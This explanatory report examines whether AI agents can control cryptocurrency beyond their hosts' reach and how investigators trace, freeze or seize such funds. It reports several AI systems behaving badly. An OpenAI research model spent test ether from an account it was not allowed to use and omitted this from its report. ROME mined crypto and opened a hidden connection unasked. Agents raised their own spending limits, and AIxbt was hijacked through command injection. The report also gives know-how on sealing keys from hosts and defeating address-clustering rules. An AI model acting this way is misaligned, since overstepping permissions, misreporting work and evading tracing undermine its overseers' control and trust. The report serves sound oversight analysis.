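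4. Can an AI buy the computing and services it needs with cryptocurrency, or must it obtain bank money and get past an identity check?
5. How well do mixers and privacy coins hide a trail, particularly when someone moves large amounts or makes regular payments?
6. Have sanctions on mixing services and prosecutions of the people behind them made those services harder to use?

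## Whether an AI can keep a key out of its host's reach

A person can keep a private key on paper or in a small device that signs payments without revealing the key to a computer. An AI agent relies on a computer for everything it remembers, so its key is in that machine's memory, files or logs. The host, meaning whoever runs the machine, can usually read all of these.

*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes a private key as a bearer asset, which no one can revoke the way a website can cancel a password. An agent that suspected its host of copying its key could move its money to a new address, but it would have to generate the new key on the same machine, where the host could copy that one too.

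Owners of agents have the same worry about hosts. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, points out that an agent on the owner's laptop is fairly easy to secure. Large language models often need more computing power than a laptop has, so the agent runs on a remote server that the owner may not trust. The proposal's designs protect the owner's money from that server. An AI could use the same designs to protect its own money, but to be independent it would also have to keep the key from its owner.

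### Four ways to store a key

The least secure place for a key is the agent's context, the text that the language model reads as it works, and Base's guide advises against putting it there. The host can read the key in the context, and so can the company that runs the language model, if the model is on another machine, and anyone who tricks the agent into repeating its instructions. The host can cut the agent's connection before the agent sends a payment, but it cannot make a blockchain reject a payment that has already been sent.

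With a wallet service such as Coinbase's or Circle's, the host can't copy the key, but it can copy the credential the agent uses to make requests, and then spend up to any limit the service enforces. The owner can revoke that credential, unlike a key. One reply to the forum proposal recommends Amazon's key-management services for cloud customers, which also let the owner restrict what the agent does. If the agent runs on Amazon's servers too, Amazon operates both the machine and the system that signs its transactions.

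Spending limits set by a wallet service also don't always hold. *AI Agents Raised Crypto Spending Limits in Controlled Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that researchers at Cornell Tech and Yale found agents could raise their own limits in some circumstances.

The third arrangement splits the key among several parties so that no single one has it. The simplest version gives shares to three parties and lets any two of them sign. Whoever sets it up picks a random number $a$ and uses it with the private key $k$ to define a straight line:

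$$f(x) = k + a\,x$$

The three parties receive $f(1)$, $f(2)$ and $f(3)$. A party can't learn anything about $k$ from one share, because a line through one point could start from any value. Two shares determine the line, so the first two parties, for example, could calculate $k = 2f(1) - f(2)$. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders after division by a very large prime number. In a threshold signature scheme, the parties produce a signature together without ever calculating $k$.

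In the forum proposal, each party runs its own copy of the agent, and the copies must agree on a payment before they sign it. Running several copies is expensive. Qu and colleagues' figures imply that running one model continuously costs $168 a week, so three copies would cost $504. Agreement is also harder for a language model than for ordinary software because, as Algithami notes, its output can vary between runs even when the input is identical.

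If a payment needs $t$ of $n$ key shares, thieves must obtain $t$ of them, while any $n - t + 1$ parties can block the payment by refusing to sign. With two of three, both numbers are two. Requiring all three makes theft harder but lets any one party stop the agent from spending. Splitting the key does little to protect it if the three servers belong to the same cloud company, or if the owner created the key before splitting it and kept a copy.

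The last arrangement keeps the key in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's operator should not be able to read. The table compares all four arrangements for a native coin. With a stablecoin, the issuer may also be able to block the payment, wherever the key is kept.

| Where the key is | Who can copy it | Who can block a payment | Who can switch the agent off |
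|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's context | The host, and anyone else who sees the context or logs | The host, before the agent sends it | The host |
| With a wallet service | The service, unless its hardware prevents this | The service, the host, and the owner through limits | The host |
| Split among three parties, any two of which can sign | Any two together | Any two together | Any two hosts, if the copies need a majority to act |
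| Sealed in hardware | Nobody, if the hardware and code are sound and the key originated inside | The host, by cutting the connection, and anyone to whom the code gives a veto | The host, and anyone to whom the code gives a kill switch |

Cryptographers have also looked for ways to avoid keeping a secret key on the server. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* describes a method in which the server produces a mathematical proof that a particular program chose the payment, and the owner's phone checks the proof and signs. A reply suggests dropping the key altogether and having a smart contract check the proof and release the money. Generating such proofs for the most advanced models takes an enormous amount of computing, so for now the method suits only fairly simple agents.

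### What sealed hardware proves

Of the four, only sealed hardware lets an agent on a single rented machine hold a key that neither host nor owner can read. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025), a case study of agents that used such hardware, explains that it isolates a program from the operating system and from anyone with physical access to the machine. Intel makes one version, and Nvidia makes another for the graphics chips that run language models. The agent's program starts inside a protected area called an enclave, where it generates its key and signs its payments.

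Outsiders can check this through remote attestation. When the program starts, the processor calculates a hash of the code, which serves as a fingerprint. The program generates its key pair and passes the public key $K$ to the processor. The processor then signs both with a key that its manufacturer has certified, and the result is called a quote:

$$\text{quote} = \text{Sign}_{\text{processor}}\big(H(\text{code}),\; K\big)$$

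An outsider checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, then compares the hash with one calculated from the developer's published source code. If both checks succeed, the outsider knows which program supplied $K$ and can read the source to see whether that program ever releases the private key. *Secure Autonomous Agent Payments* (2025) proposes wallets that pay out only when a request includes this evidence, so that a modified copy of the agent could not spend the money. It acknowledges that everyone involved must trust the hardware manufacturer.

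An attestation quote identifies the program but doesn't show whether the program is any good. An agent programmed to send all its money to the developer on request would pass attestation, and so would one that made terrible investments. The key's origin also matters. In the forum proposal, the owner creates the key and loads it into the enclave, which protects it from the host, but the owner may still have a copy.

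The hardware itself can fail. *Key Management for Autonomous AI Agents with Crypto Wallets* warns that sophisticated attacks might exploit flaws in particular designs. According to one reply, enclaves are better at preventing changes to a program than at keeping its secrets, because an attacker who can alter the program can make it reveal the key, but learning the key doesn't let an attacker alter the program. However, a thief who has the key can take an agent's savings without altering the program.

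Even when the hardware works, the operator can unplug the machine, cut the network connection, or delay the agent's messages. If the language model runs outside the enclave, whoever runs it can read what the agent sends and change the answers. The operator can also erase the machine. If no other copy of the key exists, the coins then stay on the ledger, but nobody can ever spend them.

An agent could guard against that loss by keeping its key in enclaves on several hosts' machines. Qu and colleagues' self-copying agents would take their keys to each new server they paid for. But each extra copy adds another machine on which a hardware flaw could expose the key.

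In *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, Hu and Fangting (2026) imagine agents that outlive their owners, and draft a fictional Ethereum standard, dated 2035, that requires every agent to have a human owner and a designated heir. They say that present-day enclaves let an agent generate and seal its own keys so that nobody, including whoever deployed it, can extract them or sign in its place, and that none of the companies involved can stop such an agent. They are roughly right about the keys, if the hardware and code are sound, but wrong that the agent can't be stopped, because whoever supplies its electricity can cut the power.

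Hu and Fangting also suggest that an agent that runs out of money is only frozen, and that anyone could revive it decades later by topping up its wallet. This is true of a smart contract, because the whole network stores its code. An agent on a rented server could be revived only if someone had kept its encrypted files after it stopped paying, along with hardware that could still decrypt them.

### Spore.fun and its kill switch

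Hu and Fangting's main real-world example is Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the team behind Phala Network launched in December 2024. Phala runs a marketplace for computing on sealed hardware. Hu and Rong followed the experiment for four months, collecting 17,214 posts by the original agent, reading the ledger and interviewing two of the developers.

Each agent created a joke cryptocurrency, promoted it on the social network X, and was supposed to pay for its enclave out of the proceeds. An agent whose coin reached a total valuation of $500,000 could create "offspring" with altered settings. One that missed the deadline, for instance 14 days, had to destroy itself. The agents produced 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with $114,072 in its wallet.

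That wallet is a reasonable example of an AI with money its host could not simply take. But Hu and Rong report that the developers had a kill switch that let them terminate any agent at will. Sealing the keys did not prevent this, because the developers had written the code that the hardware was protecting.

The developers also intervened to help. Automated traders were watching the public wallets that funded new launches and buying each new coin before ordinary buyers could, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. Phala, which has a product to sell, describes the agents as evolving "without human intervention", but the rewrites and the kill switch seem to contradict this.

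People also set the rules for dead agents' money. According to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025), whatever remained in a dead agent's wallet went back to its parent, while Hu and Rong describe it going to a shared treasury. The two accounts differ less on how much say outsiders had. Holders of a parent's coin could vote on what its offspring would be like.

The agents also needed X, since their income depended on publicity. X limits an account to 2,400 posts a day and requires a verified phone number from accounts that use its programming interface. Its policy against "inauthentic" accounts, in place since April 2025, also allows it to suspend bots. A suspension could have cut off an agent's income even if its enclave was unbreakable. Spore.fun therefore supports the claim that an AI can have a wallet in sealed hardware, but it is poor evidence that such an AI would be free of its developers,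 let alone of the companies it relied on. Five generations of joke coins during a speculative boom are also weak evidence about steadier ways of earning a living.

### The OpenAI model that spent someone else's test ether

Most agents run on ordinary machines whose operators can read everything on them. A case at OpenAI shows that operators don't always look.

On 26 June 2026, OpenAI was training an internal research model from its GPT-5.6 Sol family. The model's task was to update a prototype for trading cryptocurrency and deploy its smart contracts on Sepolia, a network for testing Ethereum applications with ether that has no market value. Deploying a contract there still requires a fee. According to Engadget's *An OpenAI research agent 'stole' test Ethereum to finish a coding task*, OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet or permission to spend from accounts it found by itself.

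The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* reports that the model first tried and failed to get free test ether. It then turned to recovery phrases, lists of words that wallet software uses to derive private keys. Some phrases are public because developers commonly use them for testing. The model checked 362 addresses derived from such phrases, found one with enough test ether, and signed the deployment with that account's key, so the account paid the fee.

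Protos' *OpenAI agent questions its own ethics after going rogue to steal crypto* quotes reasoning in which the model considered whether using a publicly known key was ethical, then decided that the funds were "effectively abandoned" and the test ether worthless. Its final report said it had completed the task but omitted that it had spent another account's balance. Engadget calls this hiding the act. The published excerpts cover whether to use the money but not whether to mention it, so the omission may or may not have been deliberate. OpenAI, quoted by The Block, criticised the model for substituting its own judgement about likely harm for the account holder's permission.

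OpenAI discovered the incident on 25 September, 91 days later, after expanding its internal monitoring that month. The payment had been on Sepolia's public ledger the whole time, but it looked like an ordinary account paying to deploy a contract, which is what developers use Sepolia for. Only OpenAI's own records linked it to an AI. OpenAI has redacted the account's address and the amount, so the public still can't readily find the transaction, and nobody has publicly identified the account's owner.

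A theft of real ether would likely be noticed sooner than this case, which went unnoticed for three months. The victim would probably complain, and tracing companies have little reason to watch a network like this one, whose coins are worthless. The case is better evidence about what hosts can see and stop. OpenAI had the model's reasoning and the script it wrote, and could have stopped the payment by denying the model internet access, but no monitoring caught the behaviour until September. OpenAI says it has since restricted internet access in similar cases and set up alerts for its security staff.

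The model always shared control of the funds with the account's owner and everyone else who knew the phrase, any of whom could have emptied the account first.

### Who controlled the money in four other cases

There is only weak public evidence that Truth Terminal, the bot that promoted the GOAT coin, independently controlled its funds. The investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin after a conversation on X in which it gave him a wallet address. Hu and Rong say that the bot secured this money independently, but IBM's *AI agents evolve rapidly, challenging human oversight* reports that its creator, Andy Ayrey, approved its posts and decided whom it interacted with. If so, the bot could not have published even a wallet address without his consent, whoever had the key. Accounts of its GOAT holdings also conflict. Hu and Rong say that the bot issued the coin, while Marino and Juels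 say that someone gave it a wallet that already contained GOAT.

ROME, an agent built by a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, is often mentioned alongside these cases, although it may never have had any money. During training, and without being asked, it tried to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn newly issued coins) and opened a hidden connection to an outside machine. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that this set off internal security alarms and that the researchers then tightened the agent's restrictions. The episode is evidence that an agent may seek resources without instructions. The host noticed by watching its own network, without needing blockchain records, and kept control throughout.

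Marino and Juels describe Lobstar Wilde, an agent built with the software OpenClaw, which meant to tip someone about $100 and accidentally sent tokens worth $450,000. The agent controlled the funds in the sense that no person had to approve the payment and no spending limit blocked it. Its owner might well have had the key too, but could not have used it to recover tokens from someone else's address. A cap of $1,000 per payment, enforced by a wallet service, would have blocked the transfer.

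An attacker briefly took control of AIxbt, an agent that owned ether. Marino and Juels report that the attacker used a command injection, which slips instructions into an agent's input so that it treats them as legitimate, and that AIxbt sent away ether worth $100,000. The attacker needed the agent's signature but not a copy of its key. Trolls did something similar to Spore.fun's agents for amusement, repeating an insult until it filled the agents' stored memories and they echoed it back. Sealed hardware doesn't protect against this kind of attack, because the enclave would sign the attacker's payment just as it would any other.

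## How investigators link addresses to an actor

Outside investigators don't have internal records like the ones that linked OpenAI's model to its payment. They have to begin with the ledger, and they usually work in five steps:

1. Collect the transactions that involve a suspicious address, and those that came before and after.
2. Cluster the addresses that seem to have the same owner.
3. Label the clusters that belong to known services, such as exchanges, mixers and online drug markets.
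4. Follow the money from cluster to cluster until it reaches a company that keeps customer records.
5. Demand those records, for instance with a subpoena.

Collecting transactions is easier than labeling addresses with their owners. To label them, an investigator can send a small payment to a service and watch where it goes, or take addresses from leaked data, court documents and exchanges. The trail on the ledger generally stops at an exchange, because exchanges pool their customers' coins. A coin deposited by one customer may be withdrawn by another, and only the exchange knows whose balance a withdrawal came from.

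### Three payments and a false merger

*Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* (2021) describes the two basic rules for clustering Bitcoin addresses. Under the shared-input rule, investigators treat all the addresses that fund one transaction as having the same owner. Under the change-address rule, they look for the output that returns change to the payer and add its address to the payer's cluster.

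Suppose customers have paid an AI agent at three addresses, A1, A2 and A4. The agent then takes part in three transactions, with amounts in bitcoin:

| Transaction | Inputs | Outputs | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A1: 0.10, A2: 0.08 | S: 0.12, A3: 0.0599 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | A3: 0.0599, A4: 0.07 | X: 0.08, A5: 0.0498 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | A5: 0.0498, B1: 0.0451 | C1: 0.03, C2: 0.03, D1: 0.0197, D2: 0.0150 | 0.0002 |

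In transaction 1, the agent pays a server company at address S. Spending from A1 and A2 together requires a signature from each address's key, and separate owners rarely share keys, so investigators put A1 and A2 in one cluster under the shared-input rule. A3 probably received the change. It is new to the ledger, while S has received many payments, and the 0.12 sent to S looks more like a price than the 0.0599 sent to A3. Also, if 0.0599 were the payment, the coins at A2 would have covered it, and the agent would have had no reason to spend from A1 too. Investigators therefore add A3 to the cluster.

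Transaction 2 spends from A3 and A4 together, which adds A4 to the group, and the same reasoning about change adds A5. The 0.08 goes to X, an address that an exchange has assigned to one of its customers. Investigators can now ask the exchange who that customer is. The answer is evidence about who controls all five addresses, including A1 and A2, which had no transactions with the exchange. But the exchange's record identifies the person who received the money, who could be the agent's owner or a supplier who does not know that the buyer was an AI.

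Transaction 3 is a CoinJoin, a transaction that several people build together to confuse anyone tracing them. The agent contributes A5 and a stranger contributes B1. Each takes 0.03 at a new address and the rest as change. Software applying the shared-input rule would wrongly assign A5 and B1 to one owner and, because links chain together, merge every address already linked to either. If the stranger had 200 addresses, the software would assign those and the agent's five to the same owner, falsely linking 5 × 200 = 1,000 pairs of addresses. If the stranger had bought drugs online, the agent would appear to have done so too.

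Good software recognises many CoinJoins by their equal outputs and doesn't apply the rule to them. It can still work out who owns the change. Subtracting 0.03 and half the fee from A5's 0.0498 leaves 0.0197, so D1 is the agent's change and D2 is the stranger's. Only the two payments of 0.03 remain ambiguous. A joint transaction without equal outputs is more likely to mislead an investigator, because it can look like an ordinary payment.

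Even with perfect clusters, investigators need a convention for following money, because the ledger doesn't record which input paid for which output. Suppose the 0.10 at A1 was stolen and the 0.08 at A2 was honest income. Under a proportional rule, 56 per cent of each output is stolen money, so the server company received about 0.067 of it. Under a first-in, first-out rule, the company received the whole 0.10. Under the strictest rule, both outputs count as entirely tainted.

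### How often the rules are right

Researchers can test a change-address rule on transactions whose change output they already know. *Resurrecting Address Clustering in Bitcoin* (2021) tested more than twenty versions of such rules this way, and the table below shows five. The second column gives the share of real change outputs that the rule identified, and the third gives the share of other outputs it mistook for change. The last column is calculated from these two, for transactions with one payment and one change output.

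| How the rule picks the change | Change found | Payments mistaken for change | Correct when it gives an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other output is a rounder number | 46.7% | 1.2% | 97.5% |
| It is smaller than every input | 30.6% | 2.6% | 92.2% |
| Its next transaction has the same "locktime" (a timing setting) | 30.7% | 0.3% | 99.0% |
| It has the same type of address as the inputs | 23.7% | 3.1% | 88.4% |
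| Its next transaction has the same number of outputs | 28.3% | 12.9% | 68.7% |

Each rule misses more than half of the change. Making a rule stricter means it mislabels fewer payments as change but also finds less of the change. The strictest version of the round-number rule mislabelled only 0.1 per cent of payments as change, but it found 10.7 per cent of the change.

Small error rates add up over a long trail. In a peel chain of fifty equal withdrawals, the investigator has to identify the change at each one. If every guess were independently right 97.5 per cent of the time, the chance of getting all fifty right would be

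$$0.975^{50} \approx 0.28$$

If a rule is right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, the chance that it links all fifty withdrawals correctly is about 0.61. Real errors are not independent, since a launderer tends to use the same wallet software throughout, and a rule that suits that software will keep working. Fifty withdrawals of the same size are also a clue. The calculation still shows why an investigator wants several rules to agree before relying on a long chain.

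The test covered ordinary transactions, whose senders mostly had no reason to defeat the rules. An agent that writes its own wallet software could make its change a round number or set the locktime at random. Avoiding the shared-input rule costs more in fees. An agent with a hundred small payments from customers and one large bill must either combine the payments, which links the addresses, or pay the bill in many separate transactions, each with its own fee. Even if it pays separately, the supplier would have a record that all the transactions settled one invoice.

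*Bitcoin Address Clustering Method Based on Multiple Heuristic Conditions* describes the shared-input rule as highly accurate and says most analysis still depends on it. The change-address rule is weaker.

### Ethereum and transfers between blockchains

Neither rule works on an ordinary Ethereum payment, because it comes from one account and leaves no change. To link several accounts to one owner, investigators look for other connections between them.

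Investigators can link Ethereum accounts by tracing where an account's first ether came from. A new account can't pay fees until someone sends it ether, and the sender is often the account's owner. Investigators also look for shared deposit addresses. Exchanges commonly give each customer a personal deposit address and then sweep the money into a central account, so two accounts that pay into the same deposit address may belong to the same customer. However, one of them could belong to someone who owed that customer money.

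Both clues are less reliable for AI agents. If a wallet company funds ten thousand customers' wallets from one account, the wallets appear to belong to one owner. An agent that only spends USDC through x402 may never receive the first deposit of ether that would link it to someone.

Moving to another blockchain doesn't always break the trail either. The same private key normally gives the same address on Ethereum and on networks modelled on it, such as Base, so an agent that carelessly reuses its key keeps the same address. Transfers between blockchains often go through a bridge, a service that takes in coins on one network and releases equivalent coins on another. Many bridges record the destination on the ledger, where investigators can read it.

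Swap services that keep their own books are harder. The investigator has to look for a withdrawal of about the right size soon after the deposit, and some will match by coincidence. If a service makes $r$ withdrawals a minute, the investigator searches a window of $w$ minutes, and a fraction $q$ of unrelated withdrawals are about the right size, the expected number of false matches is

$$r \times w \times q$$

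If there are 20 withdrawals a minute and 1 per cent of them are the right size, a ten-minute window would contain two false candidates as well as the true one. There would be fewer false candidates if the amount were unusual, and more if the money were split into common amounts. TRM Labs reports that thieves still send stolen ether through bridges, swap services without identity checks, and exchange deposit addresses, often converting it to bitcoin on the way. A company that checks only the first address to receive stolen money will therefore miss most of the route.

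### The Bitcoin Fog case

The most thorough public argument about these methods took place in *United States v. Sterlingov*. In March 2024 a jury in Washington, D.C., convicted Roman Sterlingov, a Russian-Swedish national, of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer that opened in 2011, and of conspiring to launder money. He was sentenced to twelve and a half years in prison and maintains that he was only a user.

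The government's experts relied on Reactor, tracing software from Chainalysis. They used it to associate more than 900,000 addresses with the mixer, according to Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024), an account by lawyers at Ballard Spahr. Reactor combines the shared-input rule with patterns specific to individual services and with information from outside the ledger.

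Sterlingov's lawyers asked the judge to exclude the evidence. Under the *Daubert* standard, a federal judge decides whether expert testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear, considering whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has had peer review, what its error rate is, and whether specialists accept it. In February 2024 the judge let in the testimony of Luke Scholl of the FBI and Elizabeth Bisbee of Chainalysis. He accepted that Reactor itself had not had peer review and that Chainalysis had no compiled error rate. Other evidence persuaded him:

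- Scholl said that exchanges' answers to subpoenas routinely confirmed Reactor's attributions.
- Undercover agents had sent money through Bitcoin Fog, and Reactor attributed the addresses correctly, which Scholl confirmed by tracing them by hand.
- Competing software gave similar, though slightly different, results.
- A cooperating defendant reviewed a set of clustered addresses for the government and found 99.9146 per cent of them correct.
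- Sterlingov himself had acknowledged that Reactor correctly linked his accounts to Bitcoin Fog.

If the cooperating defendant's figure held for all 900,000 addresses, about 770 would be wrong. There is little reason to assume it would, because the figure came from the prosecution's side and from one review, and errors don't spread evenly when a single false merger can add thousands of wrong addresses. The figure also doesn't measure how many addresses Reactor missed. Bisbee said the software is conservative and so tends to miss addresses, which is preferable in a criminal trial but less helpful to someone trying to find all of an agent's money.

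The subpoenas are better evidence, since exchanges have their own records and Scholl said such checks happen daily. But they test the software only on exchanges, and a mixer like Bitcoin Fog doesn't answer subpoenas. The undercover payments are therefore the more relevant check, though there were far fewer of them.

The two sides also fought over what the defence could inspect. Asked to let a defence expert examine Reactor's source code, Chainalysis (2023) proposed a protective order. TFTC's *Justice in the Shadows*, which takes the defence's side, complains that the court ultimately denied the defence access to the code. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, covered a separate order that let Sterlingov's lawyers, but not Sterlingov, review more details of the clustering rules. The judge thought the defence had enough information to check the results. That is reasonable for the shared-input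 rule, because anyone can repeat the work from the public ledger. But rules based on a company's private knowledge of particular services are much harder for an outsider to check.

Labeling addresses matters as much as clustering them. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bitcoin Fog Operator Convicted of Money Laundering Conspiracy* puts the amount laundered at $400 million, and at sentencing the Deputy Attorney General called the money criminal proceeds. L33tz and Baydakova's *Sterlingov Appeal* gives the government's figures as about $336 million through the mixer, of which $78 million, less than a quarter, was related to darknet markets. The rest could include money from other crimes, but the link between the $78 million and darknet markets doesn't establish that.

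### From the mixer to a man

Even after linking addresses to Bitcoin Fog, investigators needed evidence from outside the ledger to establish who ran it. One of the judges questioned that evidence closely at the appeal hearing in May 2026.

L33tz and Baydakova, who write for a publication critical of financial surveillance, describe evidence based on IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. Logins to an account in Sterlingov's name at Liberty Reserve, a defunct payment company, came from the same IP address as logins to other accounts that had dealt with Bitcoin Fog. Some of these logins were a minute apart, and in one case a login to a Bitcoin Fog-related account fell between two logins to Sterlingov's own. The prosecution's expert said it was likely that one person was behind them.

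The judge asked what "likely" was relative to, since many customers of a VPN, a service that hides users' connections behind its own, can share one IP address. In terms of probability, the objection concerns the denominator of the last fraction here:

$$\frac{P(\text{same person} \mid \text{overlap})}{P(\text{different} \mid \text{overlap})} = \frac{P(\text{same person})}{P(\text{different})} \times \frac{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{same person})}{P(\text{overlap} \mid \text{different})}$$

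Suppose the odds that the accounts have one owner are 1 to 10 based on the other evidence, and that one owner would certainly produce such an overlap. If accounts with different owners overlap this way in one in 1,000 cases, the odds rise to 100 to 1. If they do so in one in 20, because the owners share a popular VPN, the odds rise only to 2 to 1. The judge saw nothing in the record to show which rate was closer to the truth.

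The prosecution also traced 36 bitcoin from an account in Sterlingov's name at Mt. Gox, an early exchange, to Bitcoin Fog. The money went first to an outside wallet, which the expert's chart marked with a question mark, and then through several more steps. Prosecutors said that layered payments from Sterlingov's accounts had bought the mixer's domain name, and that someone in Gothenburg, where he lived, logged in to a related account on the day of the purchase. His lawyer replied that investigators had settled on him because his was the only real name they could find.

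The D.C. Circuit upheld Sterlingov's conviction on 25 September 2026. Keely (2026), in *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, reports that the court found the forensic evidence linking him to the mixer sufficiently reliable. Keely's description could refer to the IP evidence, the clustering or both. Either way, the ruling concerns what a jury may consider and does not provide the error rate that Reactor lacked.

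Investigators often need less evidence than a trial would require. Norton Rose Fulbright's *When Blockchain Analytics Meet the Daubert Test* notes that a search warrant requires only probable cause, and quotes an appeals court as saying it had never required every warrant application to rest on evidence admissible under *Daubert*. An uncertain cluster of addresses can therefore justify a search that produces better evidence. If the authorities only want to find an AI's server and switch it off, there may never be a trial at which anyone challenges the cluster.

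### Tracing with language models

TRM Labs, which sells AI tools for tracing cryptocurrency, mainly claims that AI makes investigations faster. It says AI can now group wallets and follow money across blockchains in minutes, where specialists once needed days, and that investigators can direct a complex investigation in ordinary language. It also describes using AI to combine ledger data with company registers, communications and sanctions lists.

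Speed helps most when money is still moving and someone could freeze it. It does less to resolve uncertainty about which addresses share an owner, because a language model that applies the shared-input rule to a CoinJoin will wrongly group different people's addresses, as any other program would. It might also write a persuasive explanation of the result. A fair test would give the model addresses whose owners the testers already knew, and count both the wrong links and the missed ones. An investigator can at least check individual steps by looking up the transactions the model cites on the ledger.

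Software might also try to recognise AI-run wallets by their behaviour, such as payments at every hour of the day. The difficulty is that AI-run wallets are probably rare and ordinary trading programs don't sleep either. Suppose one wallet in 1,000 belongs to an AI, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 2 per cent of the others. The chance that a flagged wallet really belongs to an AI is then

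$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.02} \approx 0.04$$

About 24 of every 25 alarms would be false. Such a detector could help choose which wallets to examine, but it would be a poor basis for blocking them.

### When the trail leads to a machine

If the actor is an AI, the customer record may have no culprit behind it. Several kinds of company could still help investigators find the AI's account or machine:

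| Who has the record | What it could identify | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | The customer who received the money | A false identity, or a customer who is only a supplier |
| Wallet service | The developer's account behind the agent's credential | The agent generates its own key |
| Cloud company | The rented machine, and the account that pays for it | A reseller that asks no questions |
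| Model provider | The customer whose credential the agent uses | A stolen credential, or a model on the agent's own server |
| Seller of online services | The IP address that sent the request | A VPN or another relay |

The cloud company's record is probably the most valuable. An AI that supports itself has trouble avoiding this record because it has to pay for the computer it runs on, whereas a human thief can spend money without revealing where they live. In the worked example, the exchange record from transaction 2 might lead only to a supplier, but the 0.12 bitcoin payment in transaction 1 went to a server company, which can look up the machine that was rented. If the company rents to resellers, investigators would also need the reseller's records. If the agent runs on a machine it has broken into, investigators have no rental payment to trace.

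Investigators could plausibly link ledger activity to an AI this way, but none of the AI cases described so far was identified like this. OpenAI and the team behind ROME found their models' behaviour in their own systems. The developers of Spore.fun and Truth Terminal were publicly known from the start.

The Bitcoin Fog evidence is also an uncertain guide to tracing an AI agent, because so much of it came from Sterlingov's life as a person. He had a home city, an exchange account in his own name and a habit of logging in to one account just after another. Logins a minute apart suggest that one person is using both accounts. They would be much weaker evidence if an agent were handling hundreds of accounts at once from a data centre and sharing its IP addresses with other customers' agents.

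With AIs, it is also less clear what counts as a single owner. The shared-input rule identifies whoever can sign for several addresses, and it works for people because they seldom share keys. But copies of an AI might share one wallet while doing different jobs, and a wallet service might sign for thousands of unrelated agents. In the OpenAI case, the model used a key derived from a public recovery phrase, so even a perfect trace would have led to an account owner who had nothing to do with the payment. If the money had been real, that owner could have been both the victim and the investigators' first suspect.

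If an agent pays for its copies' servers from one wallet, as in one of Qu and colleagues' arrangements, investigators could also identify the companies that host all of them from a single cluster. Separate wallets would hide this better, but a new copy starts with no income, so its parent has to rent its first server and perhaps send it money. Either payment can link the copy to its parent.

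## Whether traced money can be frozen or seized

Tracing money does not stop anyone from spending it. On 4 March 2025, eleven days after thieves robbed the exchange Bybit, its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 77 per cent of the stolen money was still traceable, but only 3 per cent was frozen (ForkLog, 2025).

To freeze or seize traced coins, someone with power over them has to intervene, usually in one of three ways. An exchange can block a customer's account, because it has the keys. A stablecoin issuer can disable an address. Otherwise, the authorities can obtain the private key and use it to send the coins to their own address.

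An exchange can act only on money that reaches it. On 29 October 2026 thieves took about $6.4 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and a court in Abu Dhabi later granted Binance a worldwide freezing order. According to UA.News' *Elliptic detects $247 mln movement after Binance hack*, the order covers assets held on exchanges but cannot block transfers from wallets that the thieves control. Money that an AI held with its own key would likewise be out of a court's reach until the AI deposited it with a company that obeys court orders.

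### How an issuer freezes a coin

A stablecoin's contract usually contains a list of blocked addresses next to its table of balances, and only the issuer can change the list. When someone signs a transfer of $x$ coins from address $a$, the contract checks, in effect, that

$$\text{balance}(a) \geq x \quad \text{and} \quad a \notin \text{blocked}$$

To freeze an address, the issuer sends a transaction that adds it to the list. The freeze covers the address's whole balance in that coin but not any ether it holds. It doesn't affect coins already sent to another address, so the issuer has to freeze that address too.

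Some issuers can also return the money without the thief's key. Tether, which issues the dollar coin USDT, destroys the frozen coins and issues new ones to the rightful owner. It says it has frozen more than 7 billion USDT in total and returned about 1.2 billion (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026).

Circle has frozen much less than Tether. Between 2023 and 2025, Circle froze $109 million at 372 addresses and Tether froze $3.3 billion at 7,268, according to figures from the compliance company AMLBot reported in Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*. Circle then froze about $823 million after the Binance theft, more than seven times its total for those three years.

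The companies' policies partly explain the gap. Circle acts mainly on orders from courts or regulators. Tether also acts on information from the authorities. For example, in April 2026 it froze $344 million at two addresses the day before the US Treasury listed them as belonging to Iran's central bank. An AI under suspicion might therefore be able to spend USDC for longer than USDT.

### What American law asks of issuers

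The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law, requires payment stablecoin issuers to be able to freeze coins. A company may issue these coins only if it has the technology to comply with any "lawful order" and does comply, according to the official text reproduced by RegAlert (2026). Orrick's *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026) gives a seizure warrant as an example of such an order, which can require the issuer to seize, freeze or destroy coins, or to prevent their transfer.

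In April 2026, FinCEN, the US Treasury office that combats money laundering, and OFAC, the one that administers sanctions, proposed detailed rules for stablecoin issuers. Their *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026) would treat issuers as financial institutions and require them to check the identity of their direct customers. Most people and agents get their coins from someone other than the issuer. The law firm Sidley notes that issuers would not have to monitor these later transfers, but their duty to freeze would still cover them.

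Issuers would therefore have to act on an AI's wallet when ordered to, but would have no duty to look for it. The order would have to identify the coins or the wallet with "reasonable particularity", according to Mondaq's *Treasury Announces Proposed Rule to Implement the GENIUS Act's Requirements*. An order covering "all money controlled by this AI" would probably not be specific enough. Investigators would first have to work out which addresses the AI uses, and the AI could make new ones at no cost.

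Arnold & Porter's *Implementing the GENIUS Act* explains that the proposed rules would take effect twelve months after a final version is published. Issuers can freeze funds before then, as Tether and Circle already have.

### The Bybit theft

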